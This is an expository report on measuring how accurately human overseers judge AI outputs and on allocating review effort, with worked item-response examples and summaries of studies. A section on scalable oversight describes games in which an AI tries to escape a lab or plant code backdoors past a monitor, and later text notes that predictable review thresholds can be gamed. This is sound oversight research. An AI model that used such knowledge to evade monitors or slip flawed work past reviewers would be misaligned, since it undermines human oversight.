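The standard method dates from 1973, when Fischer published the linear logistic test model. As *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* explains, it keeps the Rasch model but replaces each item's separately estimated difficulty with a weighted sum:

b = w₀ + Σ w_k x_k

Here x_k is how much of feature k the item has, w_k is how much each unit of that feature adds to the difficulty, and w₀ is a constant. Analysts estimate the weights from items that people have already answered, then apply those weights to new items. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces a family of "explanatory" item response models to this idea.

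Suppose that analysts find these (invented) weights for patches:

- each doubling in length beyond 50 lines adds 0.4;
- each library the reviewer does not know adds 0.9;
- tests that run the changed code take off 1.0;
- the constant is −0.5.

A 400-line patch is three doublings beyond 50 lines, which adds 1.2 to its predicted difficulty. With one unfamiliar library and a set of tests, the total is −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.6. The table shows the same calculation for four patches. The reviewer is the one from the earlier worked example, with an ability of 1, a guessing floor of 0.5 and an 80% reliability limit at a difficulty of 0.595.

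| Lines | Unfamiliar libraries | Tests | Predicted difficulty | Chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Yes | −1.1 | 95% |
| 400 | 1 | Yes | 0.6 | 80% |
| 400 | 1 | No | 1.6 | 68% |
| 400 | 2 | No | 2.5 | 59% |

Two patches with identical features can still differ in difficulty, so *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) adds a random term for whatever the features miss. It cites a study of a reading test for American teachers in which features such as sentence structure and required knowledge explained about 65% of the variation in difficulty. If features explained the same share for patches, and patch difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of 0.59. The first patch in the table would then almost certainly lie within the reviewer's limit, the second could fall on either side of it, and the third would have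 about a 5% chance of lying within it. Under the best-case Rasch assumptions, such a prediction is as precise as an estimate from about eleven verdicts on the patch itself.

That comparison assumes analysts know the weights exactly. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* shows how uncertain they can be. In the plain model, one feature of its number puzzles had a weight of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.07. When the researchers allowed for differences between puzzles that the features didn't explain, the weight barely changed but its standard error rose to 0.58, so the feature might have had no effect. The plain model counts many people's answers to the same few puzzles as separate evidence about the feature. For code review, 500 verdicts on 200 patches would therefore reveal more about the effect of length than 500 verdicts on 20 patches.

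A close fit can also make the method look better than it is. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* computed difficulties from item features that correlated at 0.94 with ordinary Rasch estimates, although the feature model still fitted the answers significantly worse. Both sets of estimates came from the same answers to the same items, so the correlation does not show how well the features would predict the difficulty of new items.

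The closest precedent for oversight is *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020), which models volunteers identifying animals in wildlife photographs. It models a photograph's difficulty using the camera, the site and the species. Species matters because some, such as Grant's and Thomson's gazelles, are easy to confuse. For AI outputs, the equivalent features might be the agent that produced the work, the project and the type of change.

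Researchers need items with an answer key to estimate the weights, which is a problem when a feature is correlated with having a key. For example, patches with tests are the easiest to get a key for. If no untested patch has a key, the data cannot show how much harder untested patches are to judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking patches with tests and hiding the tests from a random half of the reviewers. They cannot do this for kinds of work that have never had a key, so any prediction about that work depends on the assumption that the weights estimated from other work still apply.

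Another approach is to score a task's demands directly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with a battery of ratings called ADeLe. ADeLe treats the demands as separate dimensions, so it can produce a profile of abilities rather than the single ability per person in Fischer's model. Because it does not define a demand by how a particular population performed, a rater can score a task nobody has attempted. An oversight version would need to rate the demands of judging the output rather than producing it.

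### Whether AI models know what people find hard

It would be cheaper to ask an AI model how hard people will find an item. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked more than 20 models to estimate this for questions from four sets of exams. They gave the models each question with its correct answer and compared the estimates with results from real candidates, including more than 300 medical students per question on the American medical licensing exam. The rank correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on school mathematics.

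More capable models did not reliably give better estimates. GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the human results, while those of the more capable GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.34. The models' estimates also agreed with each other more than with the human results, so agreement among several models is poor evidence that they are right about people. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over prompts that described students of different levels raised its correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to the averaging out of noise, because the models could not convincingly imitate a weak student, and their accuracy typically changed by less than a percentage point when they were told to answer as one.

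Li and colleagues also measured difficulty by which questions the models got wrong. They say this measure matches human difficulty even less well than the models' estimates do, but their figures for the four exams (0.13 to 0.39) are almost the same as those for the average model's estimates. Either way, the models' errors are a poor guide to human difficulty. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions that people found hardest.

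Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that newer models also fail to recognize hard questions, using 1,443 reading and writing questions labelled easy, medium or hard from test data. Without examples, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them hard. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer generally made its estimates worse. The best result came from ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on about a thousand questions whose difficulty for humans had been measured. Its agreement with the true labels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.625, against 0.578 for the best prompted model.

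Models that make more mistakes may be better at imitating people who make mistakes. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models role-play classrooms of American pupils, then fitted item response models to the simulated answers. The Gemma models predicted the real difficulty of the questions better than the Llama and Qwen models, which were stronger at mathematics.

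In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether models can tell which tasks are hard for them, using 60 graduate microeconomics problems and 38 models. Each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and tried to solve it in a separate conversation. Akimitsu also made a second version of each problem by adding an irrelevant passage that left the right answer unchanged.

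| How hard the model rated the problem | Accuracy | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest group | 67% | 49% |
| Second group | 68% | 53% |
| Third group | 59% | 49% |
| Hardest group | 38% | 32% |

The ratings identified the hardest problems but were almost uninformative about the rest, and their overall correlation with accuracy was only −0.185. The irrelevant passage led the models to rate problems about 0.2 points easier, though that difference could be chance. It reduced accuracy most on the problems they had rated easy. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem cannot get worse at it, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. Even so, a low difficulty rating did not guarantee that the model would be right.

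Neither Akimitsu nor the exam studies tested whether a model can predict how hard its output will be for a person to judge. Akimitsu did not measure what people find hard, and the exam studies measured how hard questions are to answer. Attempts to predict difficulty from the text of news summaries, or from how long a task takes, either did not test this or gave weak results.

### The gap between overseer and AI

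A different way to predict success uses the relative strength of the two sides. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, an AI that tries to get past it. They give each side a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and the Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

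where E_G and E_H are the two ratings.

This is the Rasch model in other units. Multiplying each rating by ln(10)/400 converts it to logits, and the formula becomes σ(θ − b). The Guard's rating is the ability θ, and the Houdini's is the difficulty b. A gap of 400 points is 2.3 logits, or odds of ten to one, so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Difficulty here is measured for each opponent rather than for each item, as it is in the Rasch model, so it averages over everything the opponent produces. A very capable AI may write a hundred patches that anyone could check and one that nobody could, and its rating would not identify the uncheckable patch.

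Engels and colleagues also relate each side's skill at a particular game to its general capability, which they measure with ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard. They expect skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off. This amounts to a feature model whose only feature is general capability and whose weight is the slope of the line.

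They measured these slopes by having AI models play each other at four games. In the social deduction game Mafia, both sides improved with capability, but the overseeing side improved faster. In debates, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. In a role-played escape from a laboratory, stronger monitors won more often, while stronger escapees gained little. In the fourth game, an attacker hid a backdoor in a program, and capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers did better because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the inspector, so the code did not become harder to judge.

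Engels and colleagues extrapolated from these lines to chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For a final AI that is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, they estimate that the best chain succeeds 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% with backdoors, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time.

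The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the steps are independent. Nobody has observed such a chain, and no humans took part in any of the games. One hypothesis based on the formula is that the same people's accuracy as overseers would fall along a logistic curve as the AI grows more capable. To test this, researchers would need the same people to judge outputs from a series of increasingly capable models, and would need an answer key for all the outputs.

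### When the answer key is wrong

Some answer keys are less accurate than their users assumed. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues re-examined samples from fifteen benchmarks that many researchers regarded as solved. On four of them, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate of the leading models. For example, one key gave 2 as the answer to a question about how many bags of cookies someone had, although the number stated in the question was 14.

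Harder material has more faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. They traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the models. In one grading error, P/(3√6) was marked wrong because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists saw only questions on which every attempt by one model had been marked wrong, so these figures are not overall error rates. But on a benchmark of condensed matter theory, they reviewed all 50 questions and had to repair 29 and discard one.

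Having experts write the problems and solutions is not enough to prevent this. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

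If those mistakes had stayed in the key, an overseer who rightly accepted the model's answer would have been marked wrong. Such errors can shift a reliability limit substantially. Suppose that 10% of a key's accept-or-reject verdicts are wrong at random. An overseer who is right 87.5% of the time will then appear to be right only 80% of the time (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1). For the reviewer with an ability of 1, analysts would put the 80% limit at a difficulty of −0.10 instead of 0.595. No overseer could score above 90%, so analysts could not find a 95% limit. Errors that the key's authors share with overseers have the opposite effect, because they make overseers look accurate on items that both groups get wrong.

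Audits can miss those shared errors. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions on which at least one model had been marked wrong, and Chandra and colleagues rechecked cases where the model and the specialist disagreed. This approach catches errors in the answer key when the model is right but seldom when the model makes the same error, so each round of corrections moves the key closer to the answers AI models already give. Also checking a random sample of cases where the model agrees with the key or specialist would show how common these missed errors are.

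When an overseer disagrees with the answer key, sometimes nobody can tell which is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked two clinicians to answer each of 319 medical exam questions and to assess an AI model's answer. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The researchers had deliberately chosen 80% of the questions because the model disagreed with the key, which would also have raised the share of faulty questions. They set the 97 aside as unreliable, which is sensible for a benchmark, but a difficulty map that excludes such items omits the region it most needs to cover.

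### Extending the key

Later events sometimes show who was right, as when a patch that reviewers approved crashes months later. But outcomes don't reveal reviewers' false alarms unless someone also runs the patches they rejected, as researchers did with patches that agents said would make programs faster. The absence of trouble is also weak evidence that a patch is sound, since a rare fault can stay hidden for years. When a chatbot advises someone in distress, what happens next has too many causes to show whether the advice was good.

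Formal proof has no such delay. A computer checks every step of an argument written in a special language, so the answer key can cover proofs that few people could referee. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, among the problems AI agents have solved, and the solution came with a formal proof. Researchers could give mathematicians prose versions of such proofs, some with a step altered, and measure how often the mathematicians judge them correctly. But the computer confirms only that the formal statement follows from its premises. A person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question or, for a program, whether the specification describes what its users need. Failure to find a formal proof also doesn't show that an argument is wrong.

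Planted errors can be used on more tasks because they do not require a full answer key. A researcher who inserts a bug into a patch knows of one error in it, even if nobody can reliably judge the rest. The share of planted bugs that reviewers catch is their hit rate. Their false-alarm rate remains unknown, since a reviewer who rejects an unaltered patch may have found a real bug. Reviewers also have to say where the error is, or a rejection for a mistaken reason will count as a catch. Recchia and colleagues record the location or nature of each error partly for this reason.

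How hard planted errors are to find depends on who plants them and how. Recchia and colleagues used several methods:

- GPT-4 corrupted worked solutions in mathematics and science. After manual review, 95 of the 187 questions remained, and four of the corrupted solutions still arrived at the right answer.
- Experts, most of them with doctorates, received flawed solutions to graduate science questions and were asked to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They changed 165 of 198.
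- GPT-4 put bugs into working programs. The researchers ran tests to confirm each bug, then kept 325 that GPT-4 itself had failed to spot.

The last method selects bugs that are hard for GPT-4, which need not be hard for people.

Natural errors may differ from all of these. A planted error is usually a single fault in otherwise sound work. It may clash with the text around it, or it may be the only clue that something is wrong. A model that has misunderstood a problem can make errors throughout its answer that are consistent with each other. In the same collection, two doctors checked 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. Half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. Both doctors found fault with 598 sentences and they disagreed about another 479, so the errors were numerous and their boundaries were unclear. Natural errors have also survived training on human approval,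 which planted errors have not gone through. Engels and colleagues concede that the backdoors in their game were often obvious to humans.

Researchers could measure the difference in difficulty between natural and planted errors by having the same overseers look for both in work that has an answer key. If natural errors proved one logit harder to catch, and the gap held across several kinds of task, analysts could estimate the difficulty of natural errors in tasks without a key by adding one logit to the difficulty of planted ones. The comparison would still include only natural errors that somebody had found. Recchia and colleagues provide data on both kinds, but their planted errors are in mathematics, science and programming and their natural ones are in medicine, law and Lojban, so their data cannot separate the effect of an error's origin from the effect of its subject.

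## Deciding where to spend checking effort

When an AI system produces more work than people can check, they have to choose which outputs to review. Reviewing the outputs most likely to be wrong is of little use if the reviewer cannot recognise the errors.

### The allocation rule

Suppose an output contains an error with probability q. A reviewer who checks it catches the error with probability h, the hit rate, and so avoids a loss L, net of the cost of the fix. If the output is sound, the reviewer wrongly rejects it with probability f, and the false alarm costs F in needless rework. The review itself costs C. Compared with accepting the output unread, a review is worthwhile when

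q × h × L > C + (1 − q) × f × F.

A difficulty map gives h for a particular overseer and kind of output. If the map treats flawed and sound outputs separately, it also gives f. Past error rates or the AI's own confidence can provide a rough value for q.

An output with a 40% chance of containing an error can be less worth reviewing than one with a 15% chance. If the reviewer would catch only 10% of such errors in the first output, a review catches 0.04 errors on average. If the reviewer would catch 80% of them in the second, a review catches 0.12. Ignoring false alarms, the second review is worth three times as much.

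To work out what to do with the first output, suppose for illustration that L is 600 minutes, F is 100 minutes, C is 20 minutes, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs of either kind.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Value of errors caught | 24 | 72 |
| Cost of false alarms | 6 | 8.5 |
| Cost of the review | 20 | 20 |
| Net value of reviewing | −2 | 43.5 |
| Net value of rejecting unread | 180 | 5 |

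Reviewing the first output is not worth the effort, because the reviewer is as likely to reject sound work of this kind as flawed work, like the uninformed reviewer described earlier. If a replacement would be sound, it is far better for the organisation to reject the first output unread and have the work redone. The second output is worth reading, because rejecting it unread would mostly discard good work.

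### How many reviewers to use

The same organisation could have several people check one output and take the majority verdict. If each is right with probability p and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| One reviewer | Majority of three | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 99% | +5 |
| 75% | 84% | +9 |
| 40% | 35% | −5 |

The first two accuracies are the reviewer's on items of difficulty −1 and 1 in the earlier worked example. Adding two reviewers helps most when a single reviewer is right about 79% of the time, where it raises accuracy by nearly ten percentage points. When each reviewer is right less than 50% of the time, adding reviewers lowers accuracy, and the loss grows with the number added. For example, a majority of nine people who are each right 40% of the time is right only 27% of the time. The formula ignores shared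 errors, which make the gains smaller.

Accuracy below 50% on flawed outputs can come from a reviewer's leniency rather than from persuasive errors. The lenient reviewer described earlier rejected 20% of flawed patches and 5% of sound ones. A majority vote of three such reviewers would reject only 10% of the flawed patches. If a single rejection were enough to stop a patch, the three would stop 49% of the flawed patches and 14% of the sound ones. With three reviewers like the misled one, who rejected 20% of flawed patches and 40% of sound ones, the single-rejection rule would be useless because it would stop 49% of the flawed patches and 78% of the sound ones.

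Where errors tend to persuade reviewers, the organisation needs better judgement rather than more reviewers of the same ability. A single expert who is right 75% of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of any number of independent reviewers who are each right 40% of the time. A test that exposes the fault makes the item easier for everybody. The organisation could also split the judgement into parts that people can check, although AI-prepared subtasks had disappointing results in the experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier. The researchers still expect that overseeing more capable systems may require evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify, so that they can assess answers they could not have produced.

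### The price of a reviewer's time

Every minute a reviewer spends on one output also delays the outputs waiting behind it. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) analyze mathematically how this delay affects checking. They illustrate their results with simulated examples but did not observe any reviewers.

In their model, a reviewer glances at an AI draft and forms an estimate π of the chance that it contains an error. A missed error costs K, checking removes the remaining risk at a rate κ per hour, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs θ. The reviewer should check the draft only if

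π > θ/(κK), and then for (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ) hours.

The first condition can be rearranged as π × κ × K > θ, which is the allocation rule applied to the first moment of checking, without false alarms. The second formula has the same form as Lijo's formula for the best checking time, except that the price of a reviewer's minute rises with the length of the queue instead of being fixed.

In one example, drafts arrive at the same rate but more of them are risky. The extra checking and repairs lengthen the queue, so θ, the value of reviewers' time, rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the risk at which a draft is worth checking rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% risk would at first get about half an hour of checking, enough to catch 65% of errors, but after the change it gets none. Skipping that check is sensible, so checks that disappear in busy weeks are not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Telling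 reviewers to be more thorough would only lengthen the queue, whereas adding reviewers or reducing the number of drafts would lower θ.

Bartolucci and Vivo use one value of κ for all drafts, which assumes that errors are equally easy to find in every kind of work. A difficulty map would give each kind of work its own κ. If errors in one kind of draft take four times as long to find, the threshold for that kind at the original price rises from 11% to about 43%.

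Missed errors also return to the queue as repairs, which should count towards the loss L. In another of their examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of the drafts come back with repairs that take more than two hours on average. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the typical wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because occasional long jobs delay the tasks behind them. Using AI drafts shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because the saving in average time then outweighs the delays from long jobs.

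### Spreading human labels across many tasks

Some checking aims to estimate an average rather than to catch individual errors. For example, a company might use an AI's predictions, corrected with a limited number of human answers, to estimate how often customers in each of 50 groups are dissatisfied. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide the human answers among such estimates.

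For each task, let A be the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With n human answers, the squared error of the estimate is about A/n, so one more answer lowers it by about A/n². If the task has importance w and each answer costs c, the gain per unit of cost is wA/(cn²). The best plan makes this gain equal across tasks, which requires

n proportional to √(wA/c).

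A task with four times the leftover variance should therefore get twice as many answers. Because A isn't known in advance, the method collects three answers per task, estimates A, and then repeatedly adds an answer to the task where it looks most valuable. It gives higher priority to tasks whose A is still uncertain, in case the early estimates were too low.

In simulations with 100 tasks, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with 18% to 23% fewer human answers. Ye and colleagues then tested it on real answers to 68 survey questions, each with 651 to 2,058 respondents, using an AI model's predictions of each respondent's answers. They ran 500 simulations, drawing at random from the existing human answers. With budgets of 2,000 answers or more, the method needed only 2.5% to 4.5% fewer answers than an equal split. Below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, an equal split was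 more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, the method underestimated A after a run of identical early answers and stopped asking too soon. The gains were larger in constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty varied together, with errors up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

This method treats the average human answer as the truth, which is reasonable for a survey of opinions. But if every reviewer misses the same flaw, their verdicts do not vary, A is close to zero, and the method assigns few further reviews to a task that needs a different kind of check. The method also gives harder tasks more labels, because averaging removes random error, whereas the allocation rule withholds reviews from tasks where overseers seldom catch the error. The two rules are right for different tasks. The square-root rule suits those where people's answers are noisy but right on average, and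 a difficulty map can show which tasks those are.

### Routing items between models and people

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online furniture retailer Wayfair for deciding who should check product images. An image can be a product's main picture only if it meets 11 rules, some objective (e.g. no visible person) and some a matter of judgement (e.g. the product is the main focus). The company had 9,358 images with human labels and used 1,405 of them as the test set.

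The system assigns each image to a cheap AI model, the same model with extra reasoning, or a person. It uses the image and its description to predict how likely each version of the model is to be right and how likely both are to fail. It refers the image to a person if both versions seem likely to fail or neither seems reliable. Otherwise, it uses extra reasoning only if the expected gain in accuracy justifies the cost.

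| Method | Accuracy | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 68.0% | 0% |
| Model with reasoning alone | 69.3% | 0% |
| Routing between the two models | 69.5% | 0% |
| Routing by the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| The full system | 82.8% | 21.7% |

The full system also spent 66% less on reasoning than always using it would, while routing by stated confidence spent 55% less. But Lyu and colleagues counted every image sent to a person as correct, so in the allocation rule's terms, their system estimates q and assumes that h is 1. Those images contribute 21.7 points of the system's 82.8% accuracy. If people were right on 75% of them, accuracy would fall to 77.4%. If people were right on only about 39%, human review would add nothing to the 69.5% that the models reached by themselves.

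People probably do better than 39% on product photographs. However, the referred images are those that are hard for the models, and some are hard because the rule is vague, which would make them hard for people too. The data come from a real business, but the experiment did not measure how accurately the business's reviewers judge the images they receive.

### Another opinion or a different source

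After one person approves a label, an organisation can ask for a second approval, commission a fresh label, pay for an expert's ruling, or stop. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse this choice when reviewers may share a bias. In their example, a rater prefers the longer of two AI responses, and the reviewers who follow also like long responses.

In an invented example, 80% of labels are right, and reviewers approve right labels 90% of the time. Half of the wrong labels have a feature that misleads every reviewer, so reviewers approve those 90% of the time too. They approve the other wrong labels 20% of the time. The table gives the chance that a label is right after a run of approvals, as calculated by an analyst who treats reviews as independent and by one who accounts for the reviewers' shared bias.

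| Approvals in a row | Treated as independent | Allowing for shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 89% |

The first analyst, who assumes the approvals are independent, grows steadily more certain, and Yang and colleagues prove that such an analyst can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. The second analyst stops learning almost at once, because a long run of approvals rules out the wrong labels that reviewers can recognise but not the ones that mislead them. Yang and colleagues also work out when a new label can settle whether the old one is right, even though another approval cannot. Roughly, the source of the new label has to respond differently when the old label is right than when it only looks right.

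Their method tracks the two possibilities together and plans several steps ahead, weighing the cost of each action against the risk of accepting a wrong label. In simulations where shared bias made repeated approvals unreliable, its expected loss was 4.65% lower than when correctness and bias were tracked separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one lowered the expected loss by 10.05%. They also ran the method with live AI services on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, where it made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than separate tracking and 16.99% less than planning one step ahead.

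These savings are modest, and the method is guaranteed to make the best choices only if the analyst already knows how often reviewers approve wrong labels with and without the bias. An organisation can learn those rates only from items with known answers, so the theory gives a use for a difficulty map but doesn't remove the need to build one.

### Combining human and AI fact-checkers

The best evidence from real overseers comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that appeared at a conference in 2026. The task was to decide whether individual sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences from late 2023 and early 2024, and the answer key was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

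The AI rater was a Gemini model trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. In the first experiment, 475 online workers judged the same sentences with web access but no AI help, giving an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence.

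The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual people on 75.1%, while the majority verdict of the people who judged each sentence was right on 80.6%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. The combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, significantly better than the AI alone.

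A simple formula accounts for the gain:

gain = share of items given to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

Here the share is 14.6% and the difference is 10.8 points, so the gain is 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so this figure may be slightly too high. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

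The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. Separate groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none of it. Individuals without help were right 67.3% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's searches and the evidence it had selected were right 73.3% of the time. None of the other eight kinds of help made a significant difference overall.

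The type of help changed which errors people made. The AI's full output, with its reasoning and verdicts, raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing people arguments for both verdicts had no significant effect on their accuracy, perhaps because there was so much to read.

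One significant result (p = 0.023) among nine comparisons is weak evidence by itself, because at least one of nine independent comparisons would look this good by chance about one time in five. The researchers therefore collected more verdicts with the evidence-only help. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole combination to 91.3%. However, the researchers invited back people from the earlier experiments, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

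A later round supports that suspicion. Individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their unassisted majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. Confidence-based routing still worked after the workforce changed, but the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate overall.

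Jain and colleagues also tested whether people were simply not trying, by offering some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Without AI help, accuracy barely changed across the 280 sentences (68.9% against 67.3%), but it rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Extra effort therefore helped most on the items where a human check could correct the AI.

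### Why routing failed on safety tasks

Confidence-based routing beat the AI alone in fact-checking, but the rules that Shi and colleagues tested on safety tasks did slightly worse on average than the better single source. These results are compatible because the gain from routing depends on whether people do better than the AI on the items where its confidence is low.

In fact-checking, the least confident 15% of the AI's verdicts contained 47% of its errors. On the sentences those verdicts covered, people's accuracy was only 9 points lower than on the rest, at 71.3% compared with 80.6%, while the AI's was 27 points lower. It probably helped that people could search the web and weigh the sources themselves.

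The signals were weaker on the safety tasks. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement among human raters was a weaker signal still, at 64%. On some of these tasks, even a perfect warning that the AI was unsure would have been of little use. For example, unassisted committees recognised deceptive messages no better than chance, so giving them the doubtful cases would add little unless people happened to judge those cases better.

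The measures of confidence differed too. Jain and colleagues used up to 50 runs of a model trained for the task, while Shi and colleagues asked general-purpose models how confident they were or compared five answers. More runs might have helped, but nobody has tried both methods on the same safety tasks. Choosing the threshold on the test data cannot explain the difference in results, since Shi and colleagues gave their routing rules a similar advantage. Finally, one study reports a gain of 1.6 points on a single task, and the other reports an average over eight datasets in which some combinations gained and others lost. An organisation that wants to route by confidence should first measure the two accuracies in the formula on its own kind of work.

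### Out-of-date maps, confident errors and random audits

A critic could object that any map of overseers' accuracy will soon be wrong. The fact-checkers' accuracy, for example, rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Under the Rasch model, that is a gain in ability of about 0.46 logits, enough to move a reliability limit noticeably. AI systems also change, and Ye and colleagues list changes in the AI model among the conditions they have not tested.

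Measuring overseers' accuracy regularly answers much of this objection. If overseers judge 400 items with known answers in each round, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 2.9 points, so an improvement like the fact-checkers' would be detectable. New kinds of AI error are a harder problem because old test items do not contain them, so the organisation has to keep adding recent errors to the test set.

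A more serious objection to routing by confidence is that people don't see the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of the AI fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were on sentences above the confidence threshold, which the combined system would not have sent to a person. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about their own routing rules.

Better warning signs can reduce the number of hidden errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, study panels of AI judges, which may agree for the same wrong reason. They score the risk of each panel verdict without an answer key, using how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others' votes predict, and how much the verdicts shift after small changes such as swapping the order of the answers. On MMLU, the panels' majority verdict was wrong on 23% of all items, but on only 6% of the half that the score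 rated safest. On Chatbot Arena, where the judges try to match people's preferences between chatbot replies, it was wrong on 34% of all items and just under 20% of the safest half. The score helps, but an organisation that accepted the safest half of the Chatbot Arena verdicts without checking them would still accept many errors.

Some reviews therefore have to be random. Suppose an organisation reviews the 200 riskiest of 1,000 outputs and finds 30 errors. It then checks 40 of the other 800, chosen at random, and finds two. Each of the 40 represents 20 outputs, so the best estimate is 40 more errors among the 800, which is more than the targeted reviews found. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 135, but without the random checks the organisation would have had no estimate.

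Random checks also let the router learn from its confident mistakes. Lyu and colleagues propose retraining their system on the images that people have reviewed, which are mostly the doubtful ones. A system that learns only from those gets no correction when it is confidently wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo add that a fixed threshold lets someone who wants to get bad work through aim for the kinds of output that reviewers skip. They suggest checking risky outputs more often while keeping every check partly unpredictable.

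A random audit can take little expert time, even if nearly all the work it checks is fine, but its value depends on how many errors the auditors catch. If auditors who catch every error find none in 300 random outputs, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they catch only half of the errors, that limit rises to about 2%, and if they catch one in ten, it rises to about 10%. People auditing work they had already approved would miss the same kinds of errors again, so the sampled outputs should get the strongest check available, such as review by an expert with plenty of time or a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

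## Reporting the limits of human-judged evaluations

Most people who rely on an evaluation never see how the outputs were judged. A customer might read that reviewers found 90% of an AI agent's patches acceptable, but that figure is little evidence that the patches are good unless the reviewers could recognise a bad one.

### What a report should state

This invented disclosure covers 100 patches and includes the facts a reader would need.

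| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who judged | 12 Python developers from an agency, two per patch working separately; a senior developer settled disagreements |
| On what items | A random 100 of one agent's October patches, judged only on whether they fix the bug |
| Accuracy against an answer key | Within the reliability limit: 90% of flawed patches rejected, 95% of sound ones accepted. Beyond it: 20% and 90% |
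| Agreement | Same first verdict on 88% of patches (kappa 0.33) |
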